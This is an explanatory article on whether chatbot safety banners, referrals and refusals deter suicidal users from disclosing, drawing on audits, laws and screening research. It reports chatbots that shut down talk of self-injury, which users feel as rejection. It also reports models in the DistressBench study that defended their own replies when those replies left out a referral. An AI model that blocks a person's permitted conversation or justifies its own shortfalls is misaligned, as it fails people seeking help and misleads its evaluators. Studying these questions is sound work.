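# Do visible risk flags deter vulnerable people from disclosing to chatbots?

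## What is a visible risk flag, and what would deterrence look like?

People tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about suicidal thoughts, abuse and eating disorders, and the chatbots usually respond with a visible safety message, such as a banner, a helpline number or a refusal to continue. A risk flag is any visible sign that a system has classified what a user wrote as dangerous. Companies show these messages to connect people in distress with human help, and some laws now require them to. The worry is that people who see the messages will learn to withhold certain things. Deterrence means a drop in honest disclosure caused by a flag. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot with or without a flag and then measured what they disclosed, so most of the evidence comes from related research on suicide screening, trigger warnings and helplines, and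 from experiments on confidentiality.

In an invented case, a student tells a chatbot late at night that she sometimes wishes she would not wake up. A banner with a phone number appears above the text box. The chatbot replies that it is sorry she is in pain, asks what happened today, and repeats the number in standard wording. She answers briefly. The chatbot then says that it cannot continue with this subject, and that the friend she listed as a contact in her settings may be told she is struggling. She replies that she was being dramatic and asks it to look over her essay instead.

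Perhaps she was being dramatic. But if something on the screen changed what she wrote, it could have been any of five things, which differ a good deal in their origins and consequences.

### Five signals on one screen

The banner may come from a system other than the chatbot. In Claude, it comes from a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation, according to *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic says the classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so a novelist may see the same banner as someone in danger. The user can dismiss the banner, her account is not affected whether or not she uses the helplines, and Anthropic sends the helplines nothing from the conversation. A user who has not read the help page knows none of this. She sees a box appear just after she wrote a particular sentence, and she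 may wonder who else saw the sentence. A label marking a message as sensitive raises the same doubt.

A canned referral is a message that points the user to a helpline or a professional and stays the same whatever the user said. Referrals of some kind are now close to universal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts with 17 chatbots. The chatbots gave a referral in their first reply in all but eight conversations, and nearly every referral named a specific service. Because the user was a script, the study doesn't show what a real person would have typed next.

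A refusal to continue is broader than a refusal of a particular request, because it closes the subject. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead, which still leaves the person free to talk about how she feels. By contrast, one of the 21 US adolescents who self-injure interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues, 2026) described AI therapy tools that would not stay on the topic, although "sometimes I need to talk about it". In *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), Ni and Yang argue that an abrupt stop can feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help later. They offer this as a concept for others to test, and support it with counselling theory and scattered reports from users.

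A notice that someone may be told is the only signal here that warns of a consequence outside the chat. In May 2026 OpenAI began to let adults name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then check the case, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript. Parents can receive alerts about a teenager's linked account. Passing a case to a human in this way is called escalation. Adult users have chosen this arrangement, so the notice may shock them less, but they also know before they type anything that their contact may be told.

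A chatbot can also express concern within its reply, for example by asking what happened today. Such a question need not show that the system has classified the user, since a friend might ask the same thing. Researchers still have to separate its effect from that of other elements, because it tends to arrive in the same message. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues scripted, 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety, and almost all of those also included a referral. An experiment that compared such a reply with a bland one might find that people disclosed less, or more, but it couldn't show which element caused the change.

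### Deterrence before and after speaking

Disclosure means telling a person or machine about a sensitive experience or intention. Deterrence can happen before a person speaks, when she stays silent because she has heard what happens to people who disclose such things. One adolescent told Ramirez and colleagues that the rule requiring therapists to report harm "kind of prevented me from ever looking for resources".

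Deterrence can also happen after a person has spoken, when she stops, softens what she said or disguises it. The student with the essay did this in one line. Disguise can become a habit. Another adolescent in the same interviews had never told a therapist about self-injury and had lied about it on every mental health questionnaire, because the forms lumped it together with suicidal thoughts. This adolescent objected to the classification itself, which is a problem for risk flags because they display a classification. Both adolescents were talking about therapists and forms, though, so it is a guess that a banner affects people in the same way.

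Over time, one form of deterrence can lead to the other. Someone who backs out of one conversation may never raise the subject in the next, and a study that ends with the session will miss that. A notice might also make some people more willing to speak, perhaps by showing them that the subject is allowed. A study could then find no overall change because some people disclosed more and others disclosed less.

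The most direct outcome to measure is whether a person discloses at all, but researchers often settle for a substitute. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation and rate how likely they would be to share private information. Willingness was highest with an in-person doctor and lowest with a chatbot. But these ratings are stated intentions about an imagined situation, and people may behave differently in a real one.

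How fully someone discloses is a separate matter. *Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counted the words that 96 students wrote to a chatbot and rated the depth of the information, thoughts and feelings they expressed. Students told to answer as a person they knew wrote more, and at greater overall depth, than those who answered as themselves, so both scores can rise while people reveal less about their own lives.

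Researchers can easily count how many people stop writing after a banner appears, but the reason is hard to interpret, because a person may have felt rebuffed or may have called for help. Disguise is even harder to study, since a well-disguised message looks like an ordinary one. To detect it, a researcher needs a second account from the same person, such as an anonymous questionnaire. The research agenda *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* lists as an open question whether young people try lower-risk statements on a chatbot before they share fully. If they do, the response to the first mild remark may matter more than anything that comes later.

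The last outcome is whether the person seeks help from a helpline, a doctor or someone close. Referrals are meant to encourage this, and it can improve while all the other outcomes worsen. For example, a student who closes the chat and wakes her sister has disclosed less to the chatbot but is probably better off.

### Why chat logs cannot settle the question

Even the enormous number of real conversations held by a chatbot company doesn't show who had suicidal thoughts and kept quiet about them. Suppose 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts use the same chatbot, and 400 of them would tell it if there were no notice. The company then announces that a human may review such conversations, and 80 of the 400 decide to say nothing. The logs now contain 320 conversations about suicide, but nothing that identifies the 80 who were deterred or the 600 who would have kept quiet anyway.

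The figure of 400 is invented but plausible. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, found that 45.9% of people had told another person about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Single studies can differ widely from that average. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 US adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. Both figures are for telling humans, and the share who would tell a chatbot could be quite different.

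Logs can even be misleading. Suppose 100 of the 400 people are wary and break off as soon as they see a helpline number. Without the notice, 100 of 400 conversations end at that point, or 25%. If the 80 people who now stay silent are all wary, only 20 of 320 conversations end there, or about 6%. An analyst would conclude that conversations had gone better since the notice went up.

The company could compare the weeks before and after the announcement, and a sudden drop from 400 to 320 would be some evidence of deterrence. But the company can't get the 1,000 from its logs. The number of users and the software that finds these conversations also change from month to month. People who reword their messages may drop out of the count even though they are still talking.

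### How many people this concerns

The best-known figure on scale is a count from logs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this rate alongside an estimated 800 million weekly users, which makes about 1.2 million people a week. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put the number of weekly users above 900 million.

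OpenAI called the 0.15% an initial analysis that might change materially. Even a low false-positive rate can substantially inflate an estimate of something this rare. Among 10,000 users, 0.15% is 15 people, and a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others adds about 10 false cases. The estimate also leaves out everyone who kept quiet or spoke too indirectly for the detector, so it corresponds to the 320 in the example above.

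A survey can reach people whom the logs miss. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the United States, of whom 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release from the research organisation RAND. The question was about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so it covers far more than suicidal thoughts.

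Of those who had used a chatbot this way, 63.3% had told no one about using it. They had not necessarily hidden their distress, since young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to be users. But people who don't know that a teenager confides in a chatbot are unlikely to notice when she stops.

### Finding the people who said nothing

To find the missing 80, a researcher has to control who sees the notice. In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants see it, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. If the researcher showed the notice to 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts and withheld it from another 1,000, they could see the gap between 320 and 400.

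Many studies in this field report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people with it divided by the number without it, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In the example, the odds of speaking are 400/600, or 0.67, without the notice and 320/680, or 0.47, with it. The odds ratio is therefore 0.71. The share who speak falls by a fifth, from 40% to 32%, so reading 0.71 as a 29% fall in that share overstates the effect.

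The mistake gets worse with large odds ratios. Nepal and colleagues report that the odds of a chatbot returning to the referral after a change of subject were about 10 times as high when the scripted user had stated an intention to die as when the user had stated a passive wish to be dead. If a chatbot returned to the referral 30% of the time after the passive wish, an odds ratio of 10 would mean it did so about 81% of the time after the stated intention, which is less than three times as often.

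Intention-to-treat analysis counts every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did next. In a chatbot trial, this includes people who saw the notice and closed the window. If the researchers analysed only those who wrote something, they would again exclude the 80.

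## What do chatbots show someone who mentions suicide?

A researcher planning that trial would have to choose which notice to show, and companies show quite different things. The model the user is talking to writes the reply, while a separate classifier usually triggers the banner. In ChatGPT, a different model may write some of the replies. Outside researchers have studied the replies much more than the banners, because they can collect thousands of replies automatically.

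### How the signals reach the screen

Companies train their models to respond to suicidal statements in particular ways. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies the company considers appropriate. On Claude.ai it also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and includes guidance on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies and rate its models' replies. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts partly disagree about what a good reply is. Training makes certain replies more likely, but the model can still word a referral differently each time or leave it out.

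Claude shows a banner when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, and the banner then does not appear again for about two hours, according to Anthropic's help page. It offers helplines for the user's location and a link to a digital safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The detection systems also look for users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, according to Anthropic's published protocol on suicide risk. A worried parent may therefore see the same banner as a person in danger.

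*An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response in Google's Gemini. If a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a module headed "Help is available". If it suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini offers a one-touch way to call, text or chat with a hotline, and this option stays available for the rest of the conversation. In a long conversation, a user would keep seeing Gemini's hotline option but would see Claude's banner only once. If flags make people guarded, Gemini's constant option seems more likely to do so, although it also saves the user from having to ask for the number later.

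All these detectors make mistakes, and companies choose which kind to make more often. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That choice is sensible if an unnecessary banner only irritates the user for a second. But if it also teaches some people to keep quiet next time, false alarms do more harm than the companies' reasoning accounts for.

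Routing to a different model is harder to see. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who doesn't ask may notice only a change in tone.

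ChatGPT can also answer more carefully because of signs of risk in an earlier chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in new chats. In the company's internal tests, this kind of update improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

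Routed replies and summaries are not risk flags in the strict sense, because the user may see no sign that the system has classified her. But she may infer it if the chatbot's tone becomes more careful right after a particular sentence. If the trial hides the banner but leaves this change in tone, it removes only part of the signal.

### What happens after the user says no

The fullest account of chatbots' replies is the September 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues. The first reply included a referral in 99.7% of the audit's scripted conversations. Clinicians on the team wrote 15 opening statements adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of clinical questions. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. The researchers ran each statement ten times on each chatbot, for a total of 150 conversations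 per chatbot.

Once a chatbot had recommended outside help, the script declined it, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". It kept refusing for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help, up to ten times. The script then asked to change the subject to medieval history, to see whether the chatbot would bring up the referral again. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending outside help. Even a suggestion to call a friend or be near other people counted as a referral.

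The chatbots behaved alike until the user refused the referral. Claude Opus 5.5 kept giving the referral through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal.

The table lists six of the chatbots to show how much the replies varied. Its last three columns give the share of replies after the first refusal that did what each heading describes.

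| Chatbot | Conversations that kept the referral through all ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 11.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
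| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A chatbot with low persistence can still address the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply and almost never mentioned anyone else who could help. Gemini 3.7 Flash did the reverse, and a user who wanted to talk would have found that difficult. No two of its 1,491 replies after a refusal were identical, but a person reading the same referral for the tenth time might not care that the wording is new.

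Chatbots rarely asked what kept the user from accepting outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged it, 173 (2.0%) did. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots. However, that result relies on the least reliable of the measures. Language models coded the replies, and on a shared sample the study's coding model coded 35.0% as containing this self-presentation, while Claude Opus 5 coded 14.5%.

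The chatbots' persistence rose only modestly with the danger the user expressed, from an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead to 4.27 after a stated intention to die. The level of danger made more difference after the change of subject, when the chatbots returned to the referral in 40.0% of conversations after the passive wish and 68.4% after the stated intention. Those pooled rates give an odds ratio of about 3.2, while Nepal and colleagues report 10 after adjusting for which chatbot was answering. Some chatbots nearly always returned to the referral and others nearly never did, and pooling such different chatbots shrinks the odds ratio even when severity matters a lot within each one.

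The researchers could compare two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five pairs the newer version stopped giving the referral sooner. Mean persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs, while the older version in both Claude pairs was already close to zero. Whether this change is for the worse depends on how persistent a chatbot should be, and nobody has tested how persistence affects what users do next.

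The audit also leaves out much of what app users would see. Nepal and colleagues sent their messages through a programming interface, which connects software directly to a model. They used no system prompt, and there were no app banners. In the Claude app, the company's instructions would have shaped the reply, and the classifier could have put a banner above it. The figure of 0.01 therefore covers only the text Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, and an app user might still have seen helpline numbers.

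Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, got a different impression when it tested the actual app with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Its testers reported that Claude offered crisis resources and "holds firm even when users push back or try to change the subject". They were using earlier models, with the app's safeguards in place. They may also have judged firmness differently from how the persistence score measures it. A chatbot that keeps asking whether the user is safe could look firm to a tester and still score near zero on persistence.

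### Two other audits of the reply

Users may notice that a chatbot is only handing them off if its reply doesn't invite them to keep talking. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) looked for such invitations in replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three US therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor at a time, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants put each statement into their own words and rated the model's replies, 829 in all.

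Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but only 14% invited the client to keep discussing the problem. Invitations also became rarer as the client revealed more. When a client disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Judd and colleagues worry that people may feel this withdrawal as stigma, but they did not test this with anyone. They also studied only one open model from 2025, which can't represent the chatbots most people use now.

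The chatbots in the 2026 audit seemed far more willing to talk. Apart from the three most persistent, they offered to continue in at least 82.5% of replies after a refusal. Newer models probably explain some of the gap. But the audit's script had just told the chatbot that the user would rather keep talking to it, which strongly prompts an offer to continue. An assurance such as "I'm here" also counted as an offer, whereas the therapists wanted chatbots to be open to discussing the risk itself.

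A third audit is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI. Nix (2026) covered it for TIME in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reporting that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also settled on a checklist of what a good reply should contain, mostly by rewriting drafts from a language model. Three other language models then marked the replies of 25 models against the checklists.

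The headline finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. The researchers checked 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 35.3% is therefore not the share of people in crisis who get no referral.

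Only 5.5% of the sampled conversations included no route to help. If all the conversations without a missed step included one, chatbots offered none in about 2% of the crises they recognised, which is close to what Nepal and colleagues found for first replies. Both studies suggest that current models nearly always mention outside help when they recognise a crisis, but vary in how specific that help is and whether they keep mentioning it.

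DistressBench also recorded empty replies, which an audit of wording would miss. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew agitated, but 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. An empty reply to an angry message may look to the user much like a refusal to continue.

### A test of the banner itself

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) studied a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether it sent people to the right level of medical care, so they gave it written descriptions of patients with many different conditions. One described a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a specific method in mind and wanted help. Each description came in 16 versions that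 varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

ChatGPT Health had a banner headed "Help is available", which linked to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US national helpline. The banner appeared in none of the 16 responses when the man's description included normal laboratory results. When the researchers removed the results but left his suicidal thoughts unchanged, the banner appeared in all 16.

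The researchers followed this up with more patients who had suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for 4 of 14 descriptions and never for the other 10, whichever version they used. It also tended to appear in the wrong cases. Three of the scenarios involved active suicidal thoughts and a specific method, but only one of their six descriptions set off the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method.

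Each of these prompts asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, which few people in distress would do. OpenAI may well have changed the detector since. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a banner is more likely to appear when the danger is greater. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that users cannot predict when it will appear. Someone who wanted to avoid the banner would not know which words to leave out, and might drop the subject altogether or learn to ignore the banner.

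Comparing users who saw the banner with users who didn't would also give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the two groups would differ in how they had written about their problems and possibly in how much danger they were in.

### Why the audits disagree

One reason is that they set different standards for an adequate response. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test in which none of 29 chatbots gave an adequate response. Most were apps intended for mental health care, and the researchers expected more than a mention of help. Twenty-three suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. The generous count that Nepal and colleagues used would still have included a wrong number as a referral.

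Results also depend on how far into a conversation the chatbot's replies are assessed. Rein and colleagues graded only the final reply, because it is what the user is left with. In 21% of the longer conversations they checked for missed steps, the model had offered a route to help earlier and then dropped it. Those conversations would have passed an audit of first replies. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios.

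Researchers also vary how directly the simulated user mentions suicide. Risk is easy to detect when the script states an intention to die. The company mpathic had clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns and ran them on six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. People who are deciding whether to disclose may well hint at suicide or reveal it gradually, so the near-universal referral rate in the scripted audit probably overstates how often they see a referral.

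Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good reply. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply, which had failed a criterion, alongside one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose their own, even though they could identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion's wording. When the missing item was a referral or another practical step, their answers often defended leaving it out. The models may be wrong, but the researchers treat whether such omissions are right as an open clinical question.

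### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines these broadly as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. As part of that protocol, they must show users who express suicidal thoughts a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these notifications each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

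New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar core requirements. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they find them. Illinois instead prohibited language models from providing mental health services, as Judd and colleagues note.

An operator can meet the referral duties in California and New York with a banner, a sentence in the reply or both, and can use the same words for everyone. Nepal and colleagues observe that current laws don't specify what should happen if the user declines the referral. Neither statute requires the operator to find out whether the user called anyone, kept talking or closed the window.

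The audits can't supply this information either, because their users were scripts or clinicians playing a part. A script sends its next planned message even after a tenth referral. DistressBench gives a model marks for including a safety disclaimer or another service that the clinicians asked for, and longer replies tend to score higher. Those additions would raise the score even if some of them made real people say less.

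California's annual count could mislead in the same way as a company's logs. If the notifications led some users to stop mentioning suicide, the company would report fewer notifications, and an official could easily conclude that fewer users were suicidal.

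## When do people answer suicide screening questions honestly?

Doctors, schools and armies asked people about suicide long before chatbots existed. A falling count can mislead them, just as it could mislead California's officials.

It is easy to confuse the claim that asking about suicide does harm, by upsetting people or putting the idea into their heads, with the claim that people hide the truth when asked. Harm would be a reason for a chatbot to avoid the subject. But people may hide the truth even when the subject is quite safe to raise, and then what matters is how the chatbot asks and what they expect to happen after they answer.

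### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Some doctors fear that it does. In a survey of 103 general practitioners in England, a third believed that questions about suicidal behaviour could induce thoughts of self-harm, as Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) note in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*

The best-known test of whether asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts is a trial in six New York State high schools. In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned classes to take a survey with questions about suicide (1,172 students) or one without them (1,170 students). Two days later, the researchers asked everyone about suicidal thoughts. Of the students who had already seen such questions, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others. If the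 questions had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.49). Distress was also nearly the same in both groups, right after the first survey and two days later.

The trial's results make a large rise in suicidal thoughts unlikely, but a trial of this size can miss a small one. A rough calculation puts the true difference between about 1 percentage point fewer students with suicidal thoughts and about 2.5 points more. The real range is somewhat wider because the researchers randomised whole classes, and classmates tend to resemble each other.

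PsychiatryOnline reported that among depressed students, who seemed most vulnerable, 18.9% of those who had seen the suicide questions later expressed suicidal thoughts, against 23.8% of those who had not. Gould thought the questions might have come as a relief. That is plausible, but some students may instead have regretted their first answers and said less the second time. The full sample shows no sign of this, since students who had already answered such questions reported slightly more suicidal thoughts than those who had not.

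Trials with adults are also fairly reassuring. In *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, Crawford and colleagues studied 443 patients with signs of depression at four London general practices. They concluded that screening did not appear to make patients feel that life was not worth living.

Several reviews reach similar conclusions, although some are weaker than they sound. Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, none of which reported a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide. But several of those papers tested forms of help, such as telephone counselling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt, which could easily hide any harm from the questions. Dazzi and colleagues also describe lower distress in the New York trial as though it applied to everyone who saw the suicide questions, but Gould and colleagues found it only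 among depressed students.

The meta-analysis *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) covered 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking about suicide. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a small benefit. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 of a standard deviation after people took part, and the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour was 0.71. However, people often join studies when they feel worse than usual, so some would have improved anyway.

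Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues dealt with that problem by pooling only the eight studies that compared people who had answered such questions with people who had not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, though they wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. Their comparison is more trustworthy, so asking these questions probably makes little difference on average, and calling it a treatment would be optimistic.

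An average can hide the fact that some people feel worse and others feel better. In one study that Dazzi and colleagues review, 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts rated their suicidal feelings before and after each assessment. The ratings rose in 16.4% of 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%. In ecological momentary assessment, researchers send people short surveys on their phones several times a day. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some high-risk participants said that these surveys intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that the surveys had affected suicidal planning or behaviour.

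Repetition matters for chatbots because a regular user could face the same question many times. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarises a 2026 study in which 192 children with an average age of 10 answered screening questions every week or every month for a year. Their reports of suicidal thoughts did not rise significantly, but the study had no comparison group of unscreened children. Like nearly all this research, it also relied on what the children reported, so it could have missed a rise in suicidal thoughts if repeated questions taught some children to say no.

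### How wording changes the answer

Even a harmless question can discourage an honest reply. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) examined video recordings of 319 outpatient appointments with psychiatrists in the UK. The recordings contained 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts, all of which began with a yes-or-no question.

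The researchers classified 62 of these questions (75%) as worded towards a no. Some were negative statements, such as "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Others contained words like "any" or "ever", which in English tilt a question towards a negative answer. Patients said no to 66% of the questions worded towards a no and to 43% of those worded towards a yes. They said yes to 10% of the first group and 38% of the second.

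The remaining patients gave a longer account, usually because neither yes nor no was quite true. One woman, crying, said she would like it all to stop sometimes. Her psychiatrist rephrased the question, then asked her to confirm that she had never done anything to harm herself. When she confirmed this, the psychiatrist moved on to other symptoms. Psychiatrists generally made a detailed assessment after a yes and dropped the subject after a no.

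The psychiatrists chose their own wording, so they may have used questions that invited a no mainly with patients who seemed well. McCabe and colleagues compared the wording with symptom ratings and found no significant sign of this, but they had ratings for only 66 patients, too few to exclude a moderate difference. Most of the patients had schizophrenia, and people with other conditions might respond differently.

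The gap was wider in an English emergency department, where every patient had come in because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm after 8% of the questions that invited a no and 65% of those that invited a yes (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023, *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*). The paper reports 65%, but its counts, 12 of 20, give 60%. Open questions, such as how someone feels about the future, drew fuller and more ambivalent answers.

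Some of the clinicians' questions also made it clear that the answer could affect whether the patient went home. Six of the 46 yes-or-no questions were about what the patient would do, or whether they could keep themselves safe, if they went home. Someone who has waited for hours and wants to leave can easily work out which answer will get them discharged.

The word "suicidal" can itself deter people from disclosing. *I just held it to myself* (Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people in North America who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after birth. One said she would have denied having "suicidal thoughts" because she had grown up hearing that suicide was evil and did not connect the word with what she felt. She would have recognised herself in a question about wanting to end things or escape. But another found it easy to lie when her doctor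 asked only whether she was feeling okay. The best questions probably describe specific experiences and use the word "suicidal" sparingly. A suicide prevention banner displays the word "suicide" immediately, even to someone who has said only that she wants everything to stop.

On-screen content can also make people more open. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* (Saini, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of an interactive computer program for middle-aged men, with 48 participants who had had suicidal thoughts. Men who used the program, which encouraged them to talk to their doctor about suicide, did so more than men in the control group. The program was tailored to the individual, unlike a canned referral, but the result gives reason to doubt that on-screen messages about suicide always silence people.

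### Anonymous answers and official ones

The strongest evidence of concealment comes from soldiers. US troops returning from Iraq had to complete a health questionnaire and then be examined by a clinician, and their answers went into their medical records. Warner and colleagues asked soldiers from one brigade to answer the same mental health questions anonymously as well. On the official form, 1.2% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 4.7% on the anonymous one, according to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*. If the anonymous figure is right, the official screening missed about three in four soldiers with suicidal thoughts.

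Differences in who took part could explain at most part of the gap between the anonymous and official rates. Only 1,712 of the 2,500 invited soldiers participated, and those with problems may have been more willing to. But even if none of the other 788 had suicidal thoughts, the rate across all 2,500 would be 3.2%, still well over twice the official figure. Careless answers may also have contributed, since at such low percentages a few people ticking the wrong box would noticeably change the rate. But 20.3% of those whose anonymous answers indicated depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form.

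Many of those soldiers worried about their careers or what their superiors would think, and many believed that reporting a problem would delay their return home, although the Army never had such a policy. Comparing an anonymous form with an official one can't show which of these worries mattered, or whether having to give their names would have been enough on its own to make people hold back.

Vannoy and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations in *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (2017). They gave soldiers attending a health reassessment two extra questionnaires, one anonymous and one linked to the assessment. Soldiers reported suicidal thoughts in 5.1% of the anonymous questionnaires, 3.0% of the linked ones and 0.9% of the reassessments.

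The share of soldiers reporting suicidal thoughts was about 40% lower when their answers were linked to them (3.0%) than when they were anonymous (5.1%). It was a further 70% lower, at 0.9%, in the official reassessment. The soldiers were already identifiable before the reassessment, so something else must explain the second drop. Most likely they expected their official answers to have consequences, though the wording and setting may also have differed. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously, 56.4% had told nobody. The remaining 43.6% is close to the 45.9% who had told someone in the meta-analysis of 94 studies.

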